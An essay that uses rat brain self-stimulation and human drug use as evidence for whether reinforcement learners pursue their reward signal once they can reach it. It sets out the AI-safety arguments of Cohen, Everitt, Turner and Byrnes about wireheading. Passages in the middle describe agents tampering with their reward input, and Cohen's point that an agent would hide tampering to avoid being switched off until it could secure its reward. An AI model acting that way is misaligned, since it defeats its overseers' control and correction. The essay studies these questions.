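# Brain self-stimulation and addictive drugs as evidence about what learners do when they first reach their reward signal

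## Reward signals and what it means to reach one directly

A reward signal is a quantity inside a learner that strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it. When a hungry rat pushes through a door and finds food, its brain registers that the food was good, and the rat becomes more likely to push through that door again. The reward signal is the brain's response to the food, not the food itself. For most of the history of animal life the two came together, because an animal could set off the signal only by eating, mating, keeping warm or finding company.

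In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal found that a rat with an electrode in certain parts of its brain would work for a brief pulse of current, with no other reward. In this procedure, called intracranial self-stimulation, an animal or a person acts, usually by pressing a lever, to send current (or, in recent work, light) into its own brain. Refined drugs act chemically on some of the same circuits. Shizgal notes in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, a review of the field, that many of the drugs people abuse also make animals work harder for the current.

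Electrodes and drugs of this kind give a learner *direct access*, a way to trigger the reward signal without the outcome that normally triggers it. A learner's *first contact* is the first time it experiences the signal this way, whether or not it was trying to.

### The rat that came back to the corner

Norgren, who was later a student in Olds's laboratory, writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) that Olds had trained as an experimental psychologist and knew very little about brains when he arrived at McGill. Milner, still a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. They were aiming at the reticular formation, a brainstem network that researchers had linked to waking and arousal. Olds's first electrode landed much too far forward. An X-ray of the skull showed the miss, but the rat died before anyone could examine its brain under a microscope, so nobody could confirm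 the exact site. McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)* gives the site as the lateral septal area, towards the front of the brain.

Earlier results gave little reason to expect a reward. Milner and another student, Seth Sharpless, had theorized that activity in the reticular formation was rewarding, but Shizgal recounts that their rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received the stimulation. Delgado, Roberts and Miller at Yale had just shown that cats would learn to escape stimulation of other deep brain structures. The leading theory of the day also held that all reward came from reducing a drive such as hunger or pain, and that animals learned whatever did so. On that theory, adding excitation to a comfortable rat's brain should not have rewarded it.

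Olds put the rat in an open enclosure about three feet square and used a hand-held switch to stimulate it each time it entered one corner. In Olds's later retelling, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the rat left the corner after the first half-second pulse, circled nearby and came back. It came back sooner after the second pulse, and after the third it stayed. But in an account Olds published in 1956, quoted at length in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), the rat returned several times on the first day, then wandered off and fell asleep, and seemed really interested in the corner only on the next day. The experimenters at first took this for curiosity. They changed their minds when they found that they could draw the rat to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a pulse for every step in the right direction.

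Other people had come close to this. Norgren points out that Erna and Frederic Gibbs reported in 1936 that brain stimulation could make a cat purr. They tested more than 400 sites and got purring from three, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats worked hardest for the least current. According to Norgren, the Gibbses missed the discovery because they were studying convulsions and had no training that would lead them to look for learning.

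To convince psychologists, Olds and Milner switched to a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever that delivers a reward. The first rat they tested took two to five minutes to learn to press the lever, then pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on fifteen rats with electrodes in different places. For three hours a day, pressing a lever delivered current to the rat's brain, and for the next thirty minutes the current was off. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a thirty-second interval counted as one with a response if the rat pressed at least once in it. The results table appears in a set of exam notes, SimpleStudy's *Olds &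 Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The four rats with septal electrodes responded in 75 to 92 percent of intervals with the current on and 6 to 21 percent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, avoided the stimulation. They never responded with the current on, but did in 21 to 31 percent of intervals with it off. Most other sites had a single rat each, so the table is only a preliminary guide to which sites are rewarding.

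### Pressing rates and the first maps

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a larger survey, an attempt to sample the rat's midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. The rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 of the sites and avoided the current at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no motivational effect.

He judged this against a baseline. Rats in his box stepped on a dead pedal about 25 times in the first hour, and after that about five times an hour or less. He counted a site as rewarding when the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. Above that line the rates varied enormously with the position of the electrode tip:

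| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later University of Michigan report from the 1960s, gives a higher top rate of 10,000 presses an hour for the lateral hypothalamus, compared with about 500 for the olfactory cortex. It identifies the focus of the effect as the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and connects the front of the brain to the midbrain. The rewarding regions made up almost a third of the rat's brain.

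How persistently a rat pressed also depended on where the electrode was. The popular image of the rat that never stops describes rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. One such rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when Olds allowed it one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

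How fast an animal presses is also a rough measure of how much it values the current. Olds suspected that the rate at a site depended mostly on how many rewarding cells the current reached from the electrode tip. In the middle hypothalamus, turning up the current sometimes made rats press less, apparently because it spread to cells whose stimulation they disliked.

### How a reward signal teaches

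The modern account of learning from reward comes from machine learning, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard textbook treatment. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, connects it to the brain. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward is still to come from its present situation s. When it moves on to a new situation s′ and registers a reward r, it works out how wrong the estimate was:

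δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for a little less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error: positive if things went better than expected, negative if they went worse. The learner then shifts its old estimate some way towards the truth, with the learning rate α setting how far:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a tone sounds, then a feeder clicks, then food arrives that registers as r = 1. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, and start both value estimates at zero. On the first trial, the click produces no prediction error because the animal expects nothing from it. The food gives an error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(click) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the click gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(tone) rises to 0.225. The food then gives δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(click) rises to 0.75. After many trials,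 V(click) settles at 1 and V(tone) at 0.9, and neither the click nor the food produces any error. If the feeder then clicks and no food comes, δ = 0 − 1 = −1.

Neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine signal something close to δ, though the evidence does not show an exact match everywhere. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) summarizes evidence that these neurons fire in a burst when events turn out better than expected and dip when events turn out worse, and that over training the burst moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors one of the most influential in neuroscience, while granting that it has critics. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual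 learning trajectories* (2025) reports that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, fitted a modified error better than δ. The modified error subtracted only the prediction based on the current stimulus and left out the rest of what the animal expected.

The current from an electrode could act as the reward, r, or directly on the prediction error, δ. If it acts as r, the value of pressing rises until it equals what the current delivers, and then stops. If it forces δ to be positive, no expectation can cancel it, so the value keeps rising. With δ stuck at 1 in the example above, the value of pressing would go 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on, and every pulse would seem better than expected. In the 1990s Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed the second account, in which the rat is, in Shizgal's phrase, the victim of a "hallucination of value".

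Shizgal also describes a problem with this idea. Real connections between neurons cannot strengthen forever, so after enough pulses a weak current and a strong one should both have raised the value of pressing to its maximum, and the rat should no longer prefer either. But experienced rats keep choosing the stronger current. One possible explanation is that the electrode excites dopamine neurons mostly through the cells that feed into them, so a learned expectation could cancel some of the burst. Light can excite dopamine neurons directly in animals whose neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, and rats press vigorously for it. Shizgal proposes this kind of stimulation as a sharper test.

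### The outcome and the signal

The r in the formula is the quantity that the learner's own machinery registers when the food arrives, not the food itself. Direct access to r is possible only because the two are separate.

There is decent evidence that the stimulating current reaches the same signal as ordinary rewards rather than creating an unrelated compulsion. Shizgal reports that the current's rewarding effect adds to that of sweet or salty solutions and competes with it, which suggests that the brain measures them on a common scale. Hunger made Olds's rats press the lever faster at some electrode sites, and sex hormones did so at others. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus pressed for 15 microamperes when testosterone injections had raised its hormone level, but would not press even for 55 when the level was low.

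Unlike a meal, the current bypasses the tongue and nose and puts nothing in the stomach. Nutrients in a rat's gut make sugar water much less appealing, but they reduce the appeal of the current less. This suggests that some of the limits on eating depend on its outcome, and these limits may not apply to a learner with direct access to the reward signal.

### Two trainers

Evolution and learning both shaped the rat in the box, but by different criteria. Evolution's criterion is reproduction, because it kept the variants that left more descendants. Learning within a lifetime keeps the behaviours that came before a reward signal, so its criterion is that signal. We can call both processes trainers for convenience, without implying that either has a plan.

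In the conditions under which rats evolved, seeking reward mostly helped them survive and reproduce, because animals whose reward signals followed food and mating left more offspring than animals whose signals followed something useless. The current from an electrode brings, as Shizgal puts it, "no homeostatic or reproductive benefit" (homeostasis is the upkeep of the body's internal balance), yet the cues and actions that lead to it gain value just as they would for food. A rat that presses for the current 2,000 times an hour all night gets a great deal of reward while doing badly at surviving and reproducing.

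A person who takes a drug at the expense of health and family is an example of failed training if the trainer is evolution, but of successful training, perhaps too successful, if the trainer is reward learning. Anyone who uses addiction to support a general claim about what training produces therefore has to say which trainer they mean.

Even under the second description, we can know that a signal strengthens behaviour without knowing whether the learner was ever trying to get the signal. Before its first press, a rat in Olds's box had learned nothing about the pedal.

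### Three questions and three readings

It helps to ask separately whether a learner seeks its reward signal before first reaching it, whether it returns to the signal afterwards, and whether it gives up other things to get it.

The early rat experiments could not answer the first question, because the experimenters arranged the rat's first contact with the reward signal. In 1953 Olds operated the switch. In the boxes the rat pressed the pedal itself, but any rat that looked out of the only opening would step on it, so rats pressed it 25 times an hour even when it delivered no current. Olds later said he had used a very small box with a very large lever to make chance presses common. Some laboratories still give the animal current without waiting for it to press. In *Assessment of Addictive Behavior in Rats with Partial Knockout of the Dopamine Transporter Gene* (2026), the experimenters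 found the threshold for self-stimulation by applying current in rising steps until the rats began to press.

A rat has no way of knowing that a pedal connects to its own brain, so it never faced the choice of whether to seek the current. This evidence therefore doesn't show that rats would have declined to seek it.

The evidence on the second question is good, though it took some work to get. Sceptics suggested that the current merely excited the rat, so that almost anything it did in a small box with a big lever would press the lever. Others proposed that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. The behaviour of the first rat in the Skinner box gave them some support. After it had gone to sleep with the current off, the experimenters got it pressing again with one free shock.

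Olds tested rats in a maze where they received the current at the far end. Their first run on the first day took over 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Each of these later runs came a day after the last pulse, when any excitement or itch should have worn off, so the rats were going back for something they remembered.

An early experiment gave a hint about the third question. The experimenters kept the original rat without food for 24 hours, baited both arms of a T-shaped maze with mash, and stimulated the rat halfway down the right arm. It stopped there every time and never went on to the food. Later experiments produced much stronger results, including rats that starved themselves, but those results depend heavily on how the experimenter arranged the choice.

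Writers draw at least three different lessons from these findings. The first is that a learner shaped by reward will pursue the reward signal itself as soon as it can, and that the rats had lacked only the opportunity. Writers on artificial intelligence use "wireheading" to mean triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of pursuing the outcomes it normally follows. The second lesson is that a learner that has spent its life among ordinary outcomes comes to value them, and still values them when direct access to the signal becomes available, so it may well refuse that access. The third is that the learner has no particular desire for the signal beforehand, but first contact strengthens whatever led to it and so changes what the learner wants, possibly without making it any happier, since "wanting" can increase without "liking".

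Olds's rats fit the first and last readings equally well, because both predict that a rat will keep pressing once it has felt the current. They provide little evidence about the middle reading, since no rat had the chance to refuse its first pulse. Separating the readings requires learners that know about the signal before they feel it, or that can accept or refuse it while something else they value is also available.

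## The case that a learner will pursue the signal once it can

The best argument that a learner trained by reward will pursue the signal as soon as it can starts from a distinction that the learner can't learn through training. The argument doesn't depend on Olds's experiments with rats.

### While signal and outcome coincide

Two rats could learn in the same way but care about different things, one about eating and the other about the signal that eating sets off in its brain. As long as only food can set off that signal, both rats behave the same way and get the same reward at every step. The learning rule uses only the reward, so it makes the same adjustments in both rats, and no amount of this training can favour one over the other.

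Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, found the same problem in an idealized artificial agent. People might send the agent a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

Michael Cohen illustrates the problem with an example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has observed. In the "distal" model, reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees. The models make different predictions only if something comes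 between the box and the camera, which hasn't happened so far.

A trainer could try to break the tie by holding false numbers in front of the camera and pressing a button to show that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that a slightly longer proximal model still fits, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like researchers to test whether they do.

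So far the argument gives no reason to expect a learner to pursue the signal rather than the outcome. But signals rarely track outcomes perfectly, and when they diverge, training reinforces whatever produces the signal. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but has no calories. If a rat drinks it and registers a reward, that reward strengthens the drinking, regardless of what the drink did for the rat's body.

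### Why it pays to plan for reward

A learner does better in training if it models where its reward comes from and plans to get it. Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. Habits from one game may be little use in the next, so to do well, the agent has to spend its first few tries working out what counts as success. It has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. The observation reaches the agent through some physical channel, which a capable agent may be able to interfere with.

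Cohen's argument that the agent would pursue its signal needs four assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. It plans rationally and understands that information can be worth some effort. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. And experiments require little sacrifice. Under these assumptions, the agent will at some point put a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent plans for what the camera records. The agent deliberately arranges this first contact with its signal, which no rat in Olds's laboratory could have done.

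Cohen acknowledges that the assumption about bias can fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler model than one containing a planet, a computer and a physical system that registers wins, so the program would never test the second, proximal model. An agent that must already understand cameras and computers for its work needs to learn little more to represent the proximal model. The argument therefore applies best to learners with broad knowledge of the world.

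The argument also has a gap, because Cohen's agent is trying to find out what its reward depends on, and a learner that simply cared about food would have no reason to run the test. Cohen replies that a learner is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to. That is plausible for an extremely capable learner, but it doesn't explain how ordinary training would produce one that tries to get reward.

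### How a simple rule can train a planner

Some learning rules involve no planning. One of them, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in future if reward followed it. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such rules do not generally produce learners that aim at reward. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies that they can.

In Branwen's example, a neural network repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine, and only the left arm gives a reward. A simple network with no input and no memory learns under REINFORCE to choose left every time. If the experimenter then swaps the arms, the network keeps choosing left, and it changes only slowly even with further training. It has learned only to go left, so it makes no sense to call reward its target.

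The experimenter then uses the same rule, REINFORCE, to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one choice to the next, and feeds it a record of its past rewards. The arms swap from time to time. After training, the experimenter freezes the network's connections so that the rule can no longer change them. When the arms swap again, the network picks the wrong one a few times, say five, and then abruptly switches, because training with REINFORCE has produced a second, faster learner inside the network.

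A simple calculation shows why it could take about five misses to justify switching arms. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 60 percent of the time and the bad arm 20 percent. A miss is then twice as likely on the bad arm (80 percent against 40), so each miss in a row doubles the odds that the arms have swapped. If those odds start at 1 to 20, four misses raise them to 16 to 20. A fifth raises them to 32 to 20, which makes a swap more likely than not and the other arm the better choice.

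Branwen adds that if the network also received a sign showing which arm gave the reward, it would learn to follow the sign and switch arms without a miss. A learner of this kind can therefore go to a source of reward it has been told about, before its first contact with that source.

The phenomenon is well known. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* calls it meta-reinforcement learning and argues that planning will probably emerge inside such systems as they grow. Branwen claims only that a rule that does not itself aim at reward can produce a learner that does. Whether it does so depends on the task, the data and the amount of training. The reverse can also happen, when training compresses a planner into a habit that takes little computation.

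The slot machine offers nothing except the payoff, so the network has no separate outcome to pursue. The example shows that training can produce a learner that tracks reward flexibly, but not what that learner would do if the payoff stopped coinciding with something else it had been pursuing.

Branwen sees the same layering in evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who do. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a general pattern in which a slow outer process with a hard test, such as death or bankruptcy, trains a fast inner process that may optimize for the wrong thing. On this view, evolution would eventually eliminate a line of rats that pressed levers all night, but this would take generations and wouldn't stop any particular rat.

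Another objection is that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce a mind that aims at it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as they can. Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and tests behaviour only in real lives. It has had no time, for example, to fit human behaviour to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test behaviour in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arose. This is a reasonable answer for future machines. It applies less well to rats, which learn much faster than their species evolves but still learn largely from what has happened to them.

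### When the direct route opens

If training has produced a learner that ranks its options by the reward each will bring, then when a direct way to trigger the signal becomes available, the learner will rank it like any other option. An electrode can deliver thousands of rewards an hour without the animal having to find or eat food, so it ranks first.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Super Mario. Some versions of the game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent has to play well to raise its score until it discovers the bug, after which it could set the score directly. People can see how a trick like this leads to reward, and Everitt and colleagues find no principled reason why an advanced system designed to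 maximize reward could not see it too.

Yet the same paper describes agents that would not pursue the signal this way. These agents judge every plan by their current reward function, including plans to change that function. If the current function rewards collecting diamonds, a plan to rewrite the code to register a million diamonds while collecting none scores nothing. The case for pursuing the signal therefore applies only to learners that rank plans by the signal they will later receive.

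### The rat that dies at the lever

A version of this view is much older than machine learning. Psychological hedonists hold that people and animals ultimately do everything for pleasure, and that food and company are only means to it. On their reading, Olds's electrode delivered pleasure without those means, and the rat's pressing showed that it had been after pleasure all along. Olds encouraged this reading by calling the sites the electrode stimulated pleasure centres.

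The hedonist version is a stronger claim than the argument from training because it requires the current to feel good, which fast pressing doesn't establish. The argument from training requires only a signal that strengthens behaviour, whatever it feels like.

Writing on AI often mentions the rats, usually describing their most extreme behavior. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* opens with a rat in 1953 that worked a lever "insatiably, incessantly" and seemed to want nothing else. That first rat had no lever, and Olds wrote in 1956 that it fell asleep on the first day. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, explains the word "wireheading" with rats that pressed a lever until they died of hunger or thirst. Everitt and colleagues list the rats and hedonic drugs among real cases of reward tampering. They say the rats forgot "to eat and sleep", citing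 Olds and Milner's 1954 paper. But those rats had the current for only three hours a day, which is too short to show this, and the starvation comes from later experiments.

Even an accurate version of the story would show only that a learner that has already felt the current may choose it over food, not that the learner would have sought it beforehand.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, learners that know they can get direct access to their reward signal should pursue it before they have ever experienced it. A good description should be enough for a planner, as the sign was for Branwen's network.

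If the argument is right, most learners should pursue their reward signal once they can reach it, because the argument depends on how reward training works in general, not on unusual brains or unhappy lives. Pursuit should also be more common among learners that know more about their own reward system, since they are better able to find the direct route to the signal and see how much it offers. It would count against the view if the best-informed learners were the most reluctant.

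Alternatives should make little difference to a learner that pursues its reward signal. Food, company and interesting work matter to it for the signal they produce, so it should prefer a strong direct source to all of them. A hungry rat might still leave the lever for a meal if hunger had raised the reward from eating far enough. But it would be hard to explain why such a learner would readily give up a much stronger signal because something else was available.

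### Why most people refuse heroin

People seem to contradict these predictions. Most adults know roughly what heroin does, and many could get it if they tried, but the great majority never take it. Doctors and pharmacologists understand its effects better than anyone, and they do not usually take it either.

Defenders of the view that a learner will pursue its reward signal reasonably reply that refusing a drug can maximize reward. Addiction brings illness, poverty and lost relationships, and the drug gives less reward as tolerance grows, so someone who wants the most reward over a lifetime may do best by never starting.

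A small calculation makes the reply precise. Suppose a drug gives an immediate bonus B and then reduces reward by c in every later period. With the discount factor γ, which makes later reward count for less, the net gain from taking it is

B − c(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = B − cγ/(1 − γ)

With B = 10 and c = 1, the answer depends on how much the learner cares about the future:

| γ | Discounted later cost | Net gain | Best choice |
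|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | +6 | take it |
| 0.90 | 9 | +1 | take it |
| 0.95 | 19 | −9 | refuse |
| 0.99 | 99 | −89 | refuse |

A refusal does not show that a learner is indifferent to the signal, since two of the four learners refuse even though all four care only about reward. Cohen makes a similar point about machines. An agent that tampered with its reward in a small, visible way could expect people to switch it off, so this would be a poor way to get reward over the long run. It would do better to wait until it could secure its source of reward.

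But someone who cares about their health and their children, and not at all about their reward signal, would also refuse heroin because of the same harms. We cannot use ordinary drugs to tell the two explanations apart, because they damage both the outcomes people value and their future reward.

An offer of stimulation that stayed strong for life and did no later harm would distinguish a learner that plans for reward from someone who values the outcome itself. There would have to be no tolerance, illness or risk that the supply might fail. In the formula, c is then zero and the net gain is 10 at every value of γ, so a learner that plans for reward accepts however patient it is. Accepting should still mean giving up something the person values in the world, such as seeing their children grow up, and the stimulation should give them more reward than they would have had from it. Someone who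 values the outcome itself would then still have a reason to refuse.

Nobody can yet offer people a lifetime of stronger reward signal in exchange for abandoning their families, though researchers have surveyed people about a similar choice involving imaginary pleasure machines. If people refuse, a defender of the view could still say that the thought of leaving their families is painful now, and that this pain determines their choice because the brain adds up future reward only roughly. That may be true of people, but accepting it means giving up the prediction that a learner will pursue the signal once it can. A learner that turns down a lifetime of stronger signal because of how it feels about its family today is not pursuing the signal in the sense the view requires.

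## The case that values formed earlier hold

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, expects most learners to act roughly like a person who turns down a lifetime of stronger reward signal because of how they feel about their family today. When he wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, he believed that trained agents try to maximize reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that in general they don't.

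He defines the "reward optimizer" he doubts by its behaviour, as something that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Given a choice between the reward of eating pizza without the pizza and the pizza without the reward, it takes the reward. The definition doesn't require it to have any thoughts about reward.

### What reward strengthens

In Turner's main example, someone goes for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite, and the taste sets off the reward signal. The brain then works out which recent thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a process called credit assignment, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person may have been thinking that it would be fun to see their friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, or that it was time to get out their wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes more attracted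 to friends and pizza, and somewhat better at getting them.

A different person might have been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. The reward would then reinforce that thought, and after enough repetitions this person would do things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but he sees no reason to expect most learners to begin this way. He gives the example of a robot that gets reward for putting trash away in a room that happens to be blue. The robot could think early on that putting trash away will bring reward, but he argues that it could equally think this will make the wall blue, and nobody worries about that second thought.

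This answer overlooks that the robot eventually leaves the blue room, while reward comes with every rewarded task. Turner partly concedes this elsewhere in the essay. He says that if a learner trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them can strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only its own special skills. But he adds that the same training strengthens the rewarded activities just as much.

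As in Cohen's magic box example, training can't distinguish between two aims while they coincide. Cohen's agent decides between them by running an experiment. Turner expects the order of learning to decide, because a learner will come to care about something that accompanies reward before it comes to care about reward itself.

### The route never taken

Suppose a person trains the robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can, and the robot works out that the button produces its reward. Turner asks why the robot would then seize the button. If it pressed the button itself, the reward would make it press the button more in future, but nothing in its history has made that outcome attractive.

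A numerical example using the learning rule described earlier shows the same thing. Suppose a learner chooses each evening between seeing friends, with a reward of 1, and taking a drug, with a reward of 10. It picks whichever it currently values more, and both values start at zero. If it sees its friends first, that value climbs towards 1 while the drug's stays at 0, so it never tries the drug. If someone then slips it a single dose, the drug's value jumps to 5 with a learning rate of 0.5, and the learner chooses the drug from then on.

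Textbook theorems seem to rule this out, but they apply only to learners that try everything or know in advance how rewarding everything is. They prove that certain learners of this kind end up with the best possible policy. One method, value iteration, passes the value of a distant state back step by step to the states that lead to it. Turner notes that if cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a learner using this method would eventually travel there to take it. If the learner above chose at random once in every hundred evenings, its chance of never having tried the drug after 1,000 evenings would be 0.995 to the power of 1,000, which is less than 1 percent. Real animals can't explore like this, because one that tried every action at least once would soon be dead.

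So far the learner avoids the drug only because it has never met it, and a single accident ends that.

### Seeing the change coming

A learner that understands what the drug would do to it has better protection. The trash robot can work out that pressing the button would make it care about pressing the button, and that less trash would then get put away. It judges this plan by what it cares about now, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning applies to almost anything a learner might care about. Turner suggests that this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who has come to care about dogs, for example, doesn't want to become someone who cares only about stimulation.

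Everitt and colleagues described agents designed to judge plans this way. Turner claims that ordinary reward learning tends to produce such agents. Such a learner would refuse even a harmless, permanent supply of heroin, unlike a patient planner, who refuses the drug for the sake of later reward.

The argument applies only when the new values look bad by the standards of the old ones, because people don't resist every change to their values. They emigrate, join churches and take up demanding careers knowing that their priorities will change. Most people would see heroin addiction as a change for the worse, but they may not see a mild drug that their friends enjoy that way.

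### Byrnes on not wanting cocaine

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to control AI systems that would learn as brains do, gives a version of the argument that fits people better. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he treats the brain as having a reward function, which scores events as they happen, and a learned value function, which scores plans in advance. Training brings the value function closer to the reward function, but their scores can differ for anything the learner hasn't tried. For someone who has never tried a highly addictive drug, the reward function would score the experience as good while the value function scores the plan to take it as bad. The value function determines the choice, so the person avoids the drug.

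Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. He thinks the brain's credit assignment responds strongly to what a person has felt and hardly at all to hearsay or neuroscience papers, which would explain why people get addicted to cocaine only after using it.

This explains indifference. To explain active avoidance, Byrnes adds that a plan gets its appeal from the thoughts it contains. Going to the sweet shop is attractive because it involves the thought of eating sweets, and eating sweets has led to reward before. A plan to take heroin involves the thought of becoming an addict, which most people already hate.

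A commenter on the post thought this was too fragile. The commenter argued that an agent trained with a reward button might care about the button, but a slightly smarter one would notice the wire behind it, and then the circuit at the end of the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent could understand the wiring, and even keep a drawer of similar buttons, and still want only to have the real button pressed. He said that an agent that shorted the wire once would get hooked and want to do it again, but that it needn't want to beforehand. He gave himself as an example, since he understands addictive drugs and doesn't want them.

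The reader argued that if people learned only from reward, they would want cocaine. Since they don't, he concluded that something besides reward must shape what people want, and he proposed that evolution had built in a concern for real things. Byrnes thinks that the brain does learn from reward, but that this doesn't imply people would want cocaine. People's refusal of cocaine can't settle the disagreement, because evolution and learning both shaped every human brain. If the reader is right, that refusal is weak evidence about how a learner that evolution didn't shape would behave.

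The reader also suggested that a stupid enough agent would be content to watch videos of the button being pressed. Byrnes answered that no reward would follow the video, so the agent would learn that it wasn't the real thing. He compared the agent to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she has always loved, feels nothing, and turns it off. That's a good answer, but it is awkward for the view that earlier values hold, because it implies that they still depend on the signal. They are safe against a rival the learner has never experienced, but they fade if the signal stops following them, as the woman's love of jazz does. In the earlier example, if evenings with friends stopped being rewarding, their value would fall from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25.

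Another exchange concerned a mathematician who refuses a drug that would make her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Byrnes guessed that her ambition came from two innate rewards, satisfying curiosity and being admired, and considered variations on the offer. She would refuse a false memory of the proof, and also a pill that produced the good feeling chemically, which would seem to her much like cocaine. But some people in her place would accept a real proof given to them in secret if they could take the credit. These are guesses about an imaginary person, but they illustrate how much a refusal could depend on which thoughts the offer brings to mind.

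Another reader asked about a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to protect a secret. Byrnes replied that feeling admired is also a reward and may outweigh the pain. He may be right, but his account can explain any choice unless he specifies in advance what the innate rewards are and how strong they are.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, people who know about a drug but haven't tried it should be indifferent to it or avoid it. Pharmacologists should be no more eager to take heroin than anyone else, whereas on the rival view informed learners should be the most likely to pursue the signal. If earlier values hold, most people who become addicted will have first taken the drug before they understood it, perhaps as children or patients, or will have misjudged the risk. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from artificial learners until they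 can foresee what pressing it would do, and he compares this to keeping cocaine out of the crib.

If values formed earlier hold, we would expect some people to bind themselves in advance. Byrnes points to alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. He describes them as editing their own reward function to agree with their value function. These people have already had a lot of contact with the reward signal, so if he is right, some of their earlier values survived it.

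Binding one's later choices is also mild evidence against the patient planner. A planner with a constant discount factor γ ranks its options the same way today and tomorrow, so it has no need to restrict what it can do later. But a planner that gives extra weight to immediate reward would expect to give in later, and might take disulfiram purely to get more reward in the long run.

The view would be seriously weakened if well-informed people with full lives refused drugs only because of the harm, and accepted them once the drugs were harmless.

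### Rats, seekers and small steps

Rats probably can't foresee that a lever would change what they want, so the simpler argument applies to them rather than the one from foresight. A rat has no reason to seek a current it has never felt, but one accidental press can be enough to change that, as happened in Olds's boxes. A rat might still keep choosing food or company after feeling the current, if it valued them more, and that would take no foresight. But the view doesn't imply how often this should happen.

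People who seek out drugs are harder to explain. Some use drugs to get things they already value, such as company or relief from pain. Others have enjoyed one drug and expect to enjoy another. Turner also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and calls them the strongest remaining evidence that learners can come to value the signal. He expects caring about reward to be a secondary motive in most learners.

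In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure can stand in for reward, this is how a reward optimizer would choose by his own definition, though he says he doesn't know how the two are related in the brain. People plausibly want some things, like pizza, largely for the experience, and others, like their children's safety, mostly for other reasons.

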